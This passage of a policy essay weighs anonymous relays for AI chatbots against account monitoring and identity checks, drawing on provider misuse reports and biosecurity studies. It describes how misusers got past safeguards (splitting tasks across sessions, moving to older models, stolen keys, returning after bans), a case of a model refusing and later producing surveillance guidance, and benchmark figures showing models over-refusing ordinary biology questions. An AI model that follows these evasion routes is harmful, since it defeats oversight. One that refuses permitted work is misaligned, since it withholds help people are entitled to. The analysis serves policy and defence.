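| Tokens, with a relay that forwards prompts | LLM-Tor | The relay and its moderation service | Someone watching traffic at both ends of Tor |
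| Tokens exchanged for a key | Open Anonymity | OpenRouter | A visible network address at OpenRouter, or at the station if the two pool their records |
| Oblivious HTTP | OpenGradient | The program in the gateway's protected hardware | The relay's and gateway's records together |

The table leaves out clues in the text of a prompt and in its timing, which can undermine any of these designs. For example, someone who buys a token and spends it a minute later may be easy to pick out.

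### When organisations pool their records

Blind signatures prevent anyone from calculating which customer received a given token, even if the issuer, the station and the provider combine their complete records. They do not hide network addresses. If an Open Anonymity station and OpenRouter combined their records, they could match the address that redeemed a ticket to the key, and the key to the prompts. This would reveal little about a user who had redeemed the ticket through Tor, but it could identify one who had used a home connection.

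With Oblivious HTTP, the user depends on the relay and the gateway not to share records with each other. A contract can forbid this, but users cannot check that they comply, and a court could order both to hand over their records. Compelling both would be harder if they were in different countries. It would be safer still if neither kept logs, though users could not check that either.

### Small crowds

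The more people who could have sent a prompt, the better hidden its sender is. The issuer knows who has received tickets. If only 50 people have, anyone who obtains the list can narrow the sender of any prompt that arrives through the service to those 50. The list also shows that these people wanted to use an AI model anonymously, which could itself put them in danger under some governments.

Large relays such as Duck.ai have an advantage here because they attract people who want a free chatbot and don't think much about cryptography. A new service with stronger technical protection may hide its users less well until it grows. Pham and colleagues point out a further problem for volunteer networks in their later work on prompt anonymity. If everyone in the network already has a named account with the provider, the provider may know every possible author and have samples of their writing.

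### Lost memory

Without the provider's memory features, users have to repeat themselves, keep notes or wait for the secretary-like program that Liu proposes. If that program attached the same three paragraphs about the user's job and family to every conversation, the provider could link the conversations by searching for those paragraphs. To avoid this, the program would need to choose different details for different tasks, but some tasks would still require details that identify the user.

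Tokens can also be lost or stolen, like cash. Wiping the browser's storage deletes the tokens in it, and the issuer cannot safely replace them because it doesn't know which ones the customer has already spent. Anyone who steals a token can use it.

### The operator's account

The relay or station is a customer of the provider. Suppose 10,000 people use a relay and one of them is running a fraud. The provider sees fraudulent requests from the relay's account but cannot tell that they all came from one person. It can warn the operator, slow the account down or close it. Closing it would cut off the other 9,999 users.

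Ordinary businesses that build on a provider's models face the same risk, but they can identify and remove the customer responsible. The operator of an unlinkable service deliberately gave up that ability, which is why LLM-Tor reads prompts and gives its users pseudonyms. According to its documentation, commercial use requires some way to detect and prevent abuse. Reading prompts and assigning pseudonyms help the operator keep its account, but they also restore some of the knowledge that the service was meant to remove.

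Open Anonymity has fewer options, since its stations can neither read the prompts nor recognise a returning user. If OpenRouter or the model's provider notices abuse in a session, it may be able to cut off that session's key without affecting the rest of the station's account. But the person who used the key can redeem another ticket for a new key. Crapis and Buterin's deposits are one attempt to make that person, rather than the operator, pay for the abuse.

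## The case for account-level monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports contain two arguments for keeping a user's sessions linked. First, when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking sessions, the pattern across them may be the main sign of misuse. Second, a provider can refuse a single prompt, but it needs an account to ban someone, find out what else they did, or report them to the police.

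Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane", but together they formed a scheme to get European-made goods to Russian government and defence customers despite trade controls. The user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around those controls. A per-request monitor might have caught the briefings, but the shared account connected them to the ordinary-looking emails.

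Many published cases combine evidence from linked sessions, single conversations and sources outside the company. The three are hard to separate because the companies choose which cases to publish and seldom explain what first drew their attention to an account. The reports show that investigators use account histories a great deal, but not how many cases a provider would have missed without them.

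### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The company's case reports fill in the details:

1. Software checks each exchange as it happens. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise certain kinds of content, can block a request or flag it for review.
2. The provider combines the flags with other information about the account, such as where it connects from and how its owner registered.
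3. Investigators need a short version of what may be thousands of messages. Anthropic produced a summary for each of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It also has a tool called Clio that summarises conversations across many accounts without showing them to staff.
4. Investigators read the relevant conversations and work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They compare what they find with websites, social media and other researchers' work.
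5. The provider bans the account and looks for others that the same people run. In one surveillance case, Anthropic found a second group of accounts because it shared infrastructure with the first.
6. Engineers use the findings to improve the classifiers and to recognise the same behaviour if it returns.
7. The provider may share what it learned with other AI companies, victims, governments or the police.

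A tip from another company, a researcher or a journalist can also start an investigation.

With unlinkable inference, a provider could still check each exchange and improve its classifiers, but it would have no account to investigate or ban.

### Hacking

The clearest case for linkage comes from a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A suspected state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets around the world. Each task looked small and innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

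Linkage seems to have mattered less for detecting some of the later cases. In 2026 Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking group whose activity matched public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. The group had Claude rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, and run commands on victims' systems. A good per-request monitor might recognise either task as hacking. Investigators used the linked sessions to see how large the operation was. It had more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

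Another group, probably working from Changsha, China, targeted about fifty organisations. It saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that each new session could continue from the last. These records could also help a provider without accounts, because a session that opens with them contains evidence of what the group did earlier.

Anthropic identified two people in this group as undergraduates and reported that one was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. Investigators could presumably learn as much about an innocent user whose account they opened by mistake.

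Account records can also identify the wrong person. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, accessing Claude only through API keys stolen from other customers. The campaign lasted a month and reached the internal systems of at least 14 of its 42 targets. Anthropic's records would have attributed all this activity to the keys' owners, so investigators had to tell two users of the same account apart by what each was doing. Criminals connected to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, similarly used one victim's key for about three weeks.

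Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Those models have stricter safeguards against hacking and, since June 2026, the 30-day retention rule, so it is unclear how much either measure contributed.

### Influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaigns Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

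The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake research centre and recruited local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for. Its operators had ChatGPT write some fake leaked documents but mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

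A report of that kind could reveal an operation even without any account history. It could also mislead investigators, because the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI had to check their claims against outside evidence. Some evidence supported their claim that they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A local news outlet had reported on one of the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament later responded to coverage of it.

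The Iranian campaign is a better argument for linkage. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators wrote as seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve an article and draft a pitch to an editor looks like any freelance writer. OpenAI could connect all seven journalists to one group of accounts, but it could not identify the people or organisation responsible.

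Two other OpenAI cases show how shared ChatGPT accounts can help connect social media profiles to an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts for Rybar, a Russia-based network, and for a wider set of X and Telegram profiles with no visible connection to it. In the other case, OpenAI found that an X account had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but decided this was not enough to prove a connection.

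Anthropic reported nine influence operations in September 2026. It found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two through outside tips. Five of the nine show what the account histories added:

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What the account history added |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Contracts, scripts and staff ratings by a Russian-speaking operator |
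| Fake local news sites aimed at six continents | Its own investigations in the region | One account behind about 70 sites that looked independent |
| Invented news supporting a party in Bangladesh | Its own investigations | One person behind 29 accounts |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | The same method in use for politics and for shops' advertising |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | Its own investigations | The same mission in hundreds of sessions |

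A provider that kept the text of these sessions could have grouped some of them by their wording, without accounts. The Bangladeshi operator's software requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions every time. The campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood loaded the same mission statement into each session.

It is hard to tell how much harm the bans prevented. Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention, partly because the company caught some of the operations early. State broadcasters reached the largest audiences, and they could have continued without Claude.

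### Fraud, surveillance and weapons

A fraud case best shows why a provider might need to look beyond single conversations. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation read like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Because the studio used many throwaway accounts, Anthropic had to link accounts to each other as well as link sessions within an account.

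In another case, an Iranian developer of surveillance software used free accounts across 16 Claude organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller sessions.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic connected the sessions to three weapons programmes and a failed test launch. Within hours of that launch, the group returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the group only after it had built and fired the rocket.

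Linking sessions to an account does not guarantee that a provider will notice misuse in time. Three accounts connected to Chinese police and state security used Claude to monitor critics of the government. In one case, Claude refused a request for a report but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In another, it complied over many sessions linked to one account without any intervention.

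### Biology

Real-time blocking does not depend on accounts. Providers rely on it more in biology than in other areas because a single answer could be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

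In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of research that could support biological weapons. It believed no company had published evidence of this kind before. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. No public case yet shows account monitoring stopping someone who was trying to make a biological weapon.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The subject and the military institute named in the application worried Anthropic enough to investigate further at the account level. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service with zero data retention, which hid the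 content of that traffic.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, and the researcher used two older ones, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. So real-time blocking had limited the damage before anyone examined the account.

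The other three cases were harder for the classifiers. In one, a customer of a reseller with more than a dozen customers used the strong model Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The other two researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, which could lead to either medicines or weapons. The classifier mostly let this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

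Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot separate good from bad uses of such research, because the difference often depends on who the researcher is and what the work is for. It wants to use information about accounts and institutions, retain some data, and offer the most sensitive abilities only through trusted-access programmes, which require checking users' identities.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence supports a smaller role for account monitoring than the one argued for. A search of 30 days of activity connected to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Linked sessions showed investigators what the scientists were working on, but investigators still had to judge intentions mainly from each scientist's employer and country.

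### People who return

A ban works only if the person cannot easily open another account. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days of being banned. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities to develop the platform, and its customers could still reach Claude through other companies.

Banned users also return to OpenAI's models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian influence operation came back after OpenAI had banned it. The tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign also concerned banned users who had returned to OpenAI's models. Sharing information between companies helps because a user banned by one may move to another.

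These cases also show a weakness in treating each account as one person. One person in Bangladesh had 29 accounts, and one reseller's account served more than a dozen people. Determined misusers can get some of the unlinkability that ordinary users lack. Advocates of anonymous access could fairly say that monitoring works best on people who aren't trying to avoid it. A provider could reply that Anthropic found all 29 accounts, and that running so many takes time and money. Unlinkable inference would give everyone the same protection without the time or expense.

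### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the best-known failure, the provider had already detected the dangerous user. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified a ChatGPT account for misuse related to violence, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy, company* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided not to.

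On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, then died by suicide. The victims were the attacker's mother and stepbrother, five children and a teacher, according to DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police only when it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to SeekYourSounds, the company thought the account did not meet this threshold. The provincial government says OpenAI representatives did not mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting. A day later, OpenAI asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them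 after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT either, because OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the attacker.

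Because OpenAI had account records, it could have warned the police eight months before the attack, but it did not. An anonymous service might also have flagged the violent conversations, but its operator would not have known whom to report, even with a much lower threshold for reporting.

### When to tell the police

OpenAI defended its high threshold by arguing that reporting too many people causes harm. An unexpected police visit can be distressing, for example. People also write about violence in fiction, in anger or when they are unwell, and most of them never hurt anyone. If they thought a chatbot might report them, some who need help might stop talking about it.

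Survivors and victims' families argue that the danger here was clear enough. Families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors say the company should have called the police when it closed the account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not doing so. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

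OpenAI has since changed its policy, and by late February it said the new rules would have sent the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised better detection of returning users and a direct contact with Canadian police. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) quotes its commitment to act when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk". This wording is very close to the old wording, so the change may depend mostly on how reviewers interpret it.

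A lower threshold might have brought the police to the attacker's home in 2025, but it would also bring them to the homes of people who were never going to hurt anyone. The public cannot weigh these outcomes properly without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI reviews and how many of their owners turn out to be dangerous.

### Users flagged by mistake

Even a very accurate monitor will flag many innocent people if it covers enough users. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of OpenAI's billion weekly users, 10,000 innocent people would come under suspicion every week. Human review should clear many of them, but a stranger would first have to read their conversations.

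Users who are banned by mistake have difficulty appealing. The company that accused them also decides the appeal, and it has a reason not to explain what triggered the ban, since the explanation would help real offenders. Without an explanation, an innocent user has to guess what to deny. A banned user can also lose years of saved conversations or a tool they need for work, whereas a user who is mistakenly refused loses only one answer.

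Some people are especially likely to be blamed for someone else's misuse. A business whose API key has been stolen may look like a criminal to its provider. In one case, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning connected accounts makes it harder for offenders to return, but it can also punish people because of who they know or where they work.

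Defenders of monitoring can reply that an account history also helps clear users of suspicion. A question about a virus may look alarming on its own but harmless if the account shows two years of coursework. A provider that sees only the question has to choose between refusing many honest students and answering a few dangerous people, while one that also sees the history can be more lenient with the students.

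That reply is strongest when a classifier has made a mistake. It is weaker when someone's whole history looks suspicious for an innocent reason, as it might for a novelist who writes about terrorism or a security researcher who studies malware. These users need an explanation detailed enough to let them answer the accusation, and an appeal to a person who did not make the first decision. Providers could offer both without giving up account-level monitoring. They could also publish how often appeals succeed, which would give outsiders some idea of how many bans are mistakes.

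### Open-weight models

People who want to misuse AI can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. If these models are nearly as good as closed ones, monitoring will mostly affect honest users and careless criminals.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed models. The leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone has been able to download it since 4 November. Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the general improvement between versions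 added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

Some of the people Anthropic banned already had local alternatives. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that lets the country's intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after the ban. The Yemeni group had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

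However, many misusers still prefer closed models. They return after bans, pay resellers and steal API keys, which they would have little reason to do if a free download worked as well. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. A delay of some months can also give defenders time to fix weaknesses that a new model makes easier to find.

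Monitoring may help preserve that delay. AI developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says people connected to the Chinese company Alibaba did this without permission, collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At the peak they used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, they quickly moved to another. Anthropic also says Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. A single exchange of this kind may look like normal use, so a provider that could not link sessions would find these campaigns harder to detect and stop.

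How much this matters depends on how much the models help people do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that novices would have gained little from an open-weight model of similar strength, and that monitoring their use of the closed models of that time would have prevented little harm in this area.

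The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the open-weight models of December 2026 are considerably stronger. Its participants were also novices, while the scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training and laboratories. A model that saves weeks of planning or analysis could be useful to such scientists even if it could never teach a beginner to do the work.

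## The case for verifying customers' identity

A provider can stop banned users from returning by verifying each customer's identity before giving them access. Governments have long required this of banks under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, and many proposals for AI use the same name.

The proposals differ in whose identity they would check. Some cover companies that rent large amounts of computing power, some cover everyone who uses a model, and some cover only people who want a model's help with sensitive work such as breaking into computer systems or engineering viruses. If providers checked every user in the ordinary way, nobody could use a model anonymously, whereas checking only people doing sensitive work would leave anonymous use open to everyone else.

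### What a bank checks

A US bank has four main duties:

1. **Identify the customer.** The bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and confirms them, often from a passport or driving licence. It generally has to find out who owns or controls a company, too.
2. **Check lists.** The bank makes sure that the customer is not under sanctions.
3. **Keep reviewing.** The bank works out what normal activity looks like for this customer and watches for anything that doesn't fit.
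4. **Report suspicion.** The bank sends a report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and the law forbids it to tell the customer.

Most AI proposals focus on identifying customers and checking them against lists. Providers already do something like ongoing review when they monitor accounts. They can mostly choose whether to report misuse, which is why OpenAI could decide whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account.

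It is unclear how much crime these rules prevent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure leaves out criminals who gave up or switched to slower methods, so it probably understates the benefit. Checks before access may matter more for AI than for banking, because a bank can sometimes freeze money after a crime, but an AI provider cannot take back an answer.

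The costs are easier to measure. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. If AI follows the same pattern, small providers and relays would find identity checks harder to afford than OpenAI or Google would.

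### Companies that rent computing power

A company that rents enough AI chips can train a powerful model, and the cloud company that owns the chips may not know. In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for this market. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude nearly all ordinary customers. Cloud companies would verify any customer above it, keep records and report to the government. Egan and Heim hoped this would warn governments of sudden advances in AI. It would also help address a gap in US export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental.

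The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that the reporting requirement was based on. The identity checks kept their legal basis, an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

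Some advocates want a worldwide system of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would apply these checks to buyers of computing power as part of a "pause button" for dangerous training runs. They would also track where chips go after a sale. They compare checks before a sale to withholding tax from wages, because both prevent violations instead of punishing them later.

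None of these schemes would show what anyone asks a chatbot. They might stop some people from avoiding monitoring by renting hardware to run an open-weight model. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a threshold designed for training would miss nearly all of these people.

### Rules about who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use particular models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, describes three steps. President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A separate directive barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. OpenAI then agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners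 the administration had approved, about 20 of them according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities must block everyone to obey an order to block foreigners. With verified accounts, Anthropic might have kept the models running for Americans. But identity records would also make it easier for a government to exclude people for bad reasons. The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos told O'Brien that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

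Child protection could bring identity checks to ordinary chatbots before concern about hackers does. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require chatbot users to have an account and prove their age, for instance with government ID. Services that need no account, such as Duck.ai, would have to start requiring one. The European Union has taken a lighter approach to misuse. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose from several safeguards, one of which is limiting access to vetted users.

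### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI screens new sign-ups against international sanctions lists through Persona, an identity-checking company. The trade site Biometric Update reports that the service covers more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. OpenAI can follow up with other checks or a manual review. Someone under sanctions who signs up with a false name may still get through if OpenAI never asks for an identity document.

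Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. Most people can still use Claude without providing any, although TechRadar reported that users would soon need them "in order to use the service". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for them when someone wants certain capabilities, and as part of "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety measures. The user must photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents.

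### Access for security work

Both companies also use identity checks to decide who can get more help with computer security. Defenders often need to do what attackers do, such as breaking into a system to find out whether a flaw is serious, and the ordinary safeguards may block them.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
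|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing tools and code for attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

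An individual needs photo ID and a description of their work. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm must provide further proof, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, and can show recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

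OpenAI's programme started in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports a plan to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In August OpenAI divided it into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Organisations in Daybreak Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security tasks, but need additional approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

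Customers in both programmes give up privacy in exchange for fewer refusals. Anthropic requires everyone who enrols to accept data retention, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI does not include zero data retention by default in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and it forbids customers from reselling their access or passing other people's requests through it. A relay therefore could not offer either programme's features to anonymous users without breaking the rules.

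### Access for biology

In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biologists. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

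Organisations that want fewer obstacles when using OpenAI's general models for biology can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant has to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. The form also asks about:

- channels for reporting misconduct, such as an anonymous hotline
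- basic controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. These conditions make it partly responsible for supervising its scientists, which is much more than a bank asks of its business customers.

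### The argument for tiers

A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its products or help a criminal attack them. Offering the model to everyone gives criminals this ability too, but withholding it from everyone leaves defenders no time to prepare if criminals later get the same ability from a stolen or open-weight model. Advocates of "differential access" would give defenders the ability first, so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

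Providers would check customers more thoroughly before giving them access to more dangerous abilities. Everyone could use modest abilities, while riskier ones would be limited to known professionals. For the most dangerous abilities, the provider might keep the model to itself, run security tests for its customers and share only the results. A small water company may lack the staff to use a restricted model or pass the checks, but it could benefit from a vetted firm that protects many water companies.

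Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, apply the same idea to biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions and sorted them by who should get an answer:

- Models should refuse 249 questions about the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. The only exception would be for researchers who test the safeguards.
- Verified scientists at institutions with proper oversight should get answers to 149 questions about research that could be misused, such as general methods for engineering viruses.
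- Everyone should get answers to the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

Without verification, a provider has to treat scientists and strangers alike. Marshall and colleagues put all the questions to 52 models as an ordinary user would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted groups, so even a legitimate virologist would have had few of them answered. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%, so it would have answered most of them for a stranger.

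Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the questions that everyone should be able to ask. Identity checks are a poor remedy for this, because a student should not have to prove who they are to ask about ordinary biology. Better filters can solve part of the problem. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered nearly all the unrestricted ones.

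One company's tiers have limited effect when its competitors have none. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, so someone Anthropic turned away could have asked it instead. Marshall and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful, and a weaker model's advice may fail in the laboratory. Tiers should therefore help most when they restrict access to abilities that only the strongest closed models have.

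### Dangerous people with good credentials

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence scientist who died before facing trial, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A scientist in that position could pass any check based on identity and employer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk for this reason. Anthropic's five biology cases raised the same problem.

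Advocates can reply that a verified person has more to lose, because someone who has shown a passport and named an employer can expect investigators to find them and cannot easily return after a ban. The check also keeps out the much larger number of people who have no professional reason to ask. Insiders are the hardest case, and to catch them a provider still has to rely on the institution's supervision and its own monitoring.

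### Sold and stolen accounts

Criminals already steal API keys and resellers already share accounts, and both would have more reason to do so if verified accounts could do more.

Better login security makes account theft much harder. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's security programme have had to log in with a passkey stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief who tricks someone into revealing a password cannot copy such a key. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026, and Red Team customers already have to disable API keys.

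These measures do little to stop account owners from lending or selling access. Marshall and colleagues list shared credentials among the unsolved problems for verified access in biology. Limiting the number of users helps, as does monitoring, because a provider may notice if one researcher's account is suddenly used for several unrelated jobs. Selling a verified account is also riskier than selling an anonymous one, because investigators can trace the buyer's actions to the seller.

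### People without the right papers

The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a provider will not accept. In September 2023 Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies, so exiles who feared arrest could not safely replace theirs. Anthropic rejects expired documents, so an exiled Belarusian security researcher whose passport has expired could fail its identity check.

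People with valid documents can also have trouble. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher wrote that OpenAI rejected them even though Persona had confirmed their identity. Anthropic had verified the same person without difficulty. In another post, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a bug hunter named Alenezi described a check that failed repeatedly. Two complaints are too few to show how often this happens, and neither company has published its failure rate.

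The usual reply is that tiers limit the harm, because someone who fails the check loses help with sensitive work but can still use the model for everything else. This is a good answer as long as providers keep ordinary use open, but Anthropic's "platform integrity checks" already allow it to ask for ID for reasons other than sensitive work, and an age-verification law could extend checks to everyone. Providers could also accept other evidence, such as a recommendation from a known research group, but they would have to keep impostors from using the same route.

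### Leaked documents

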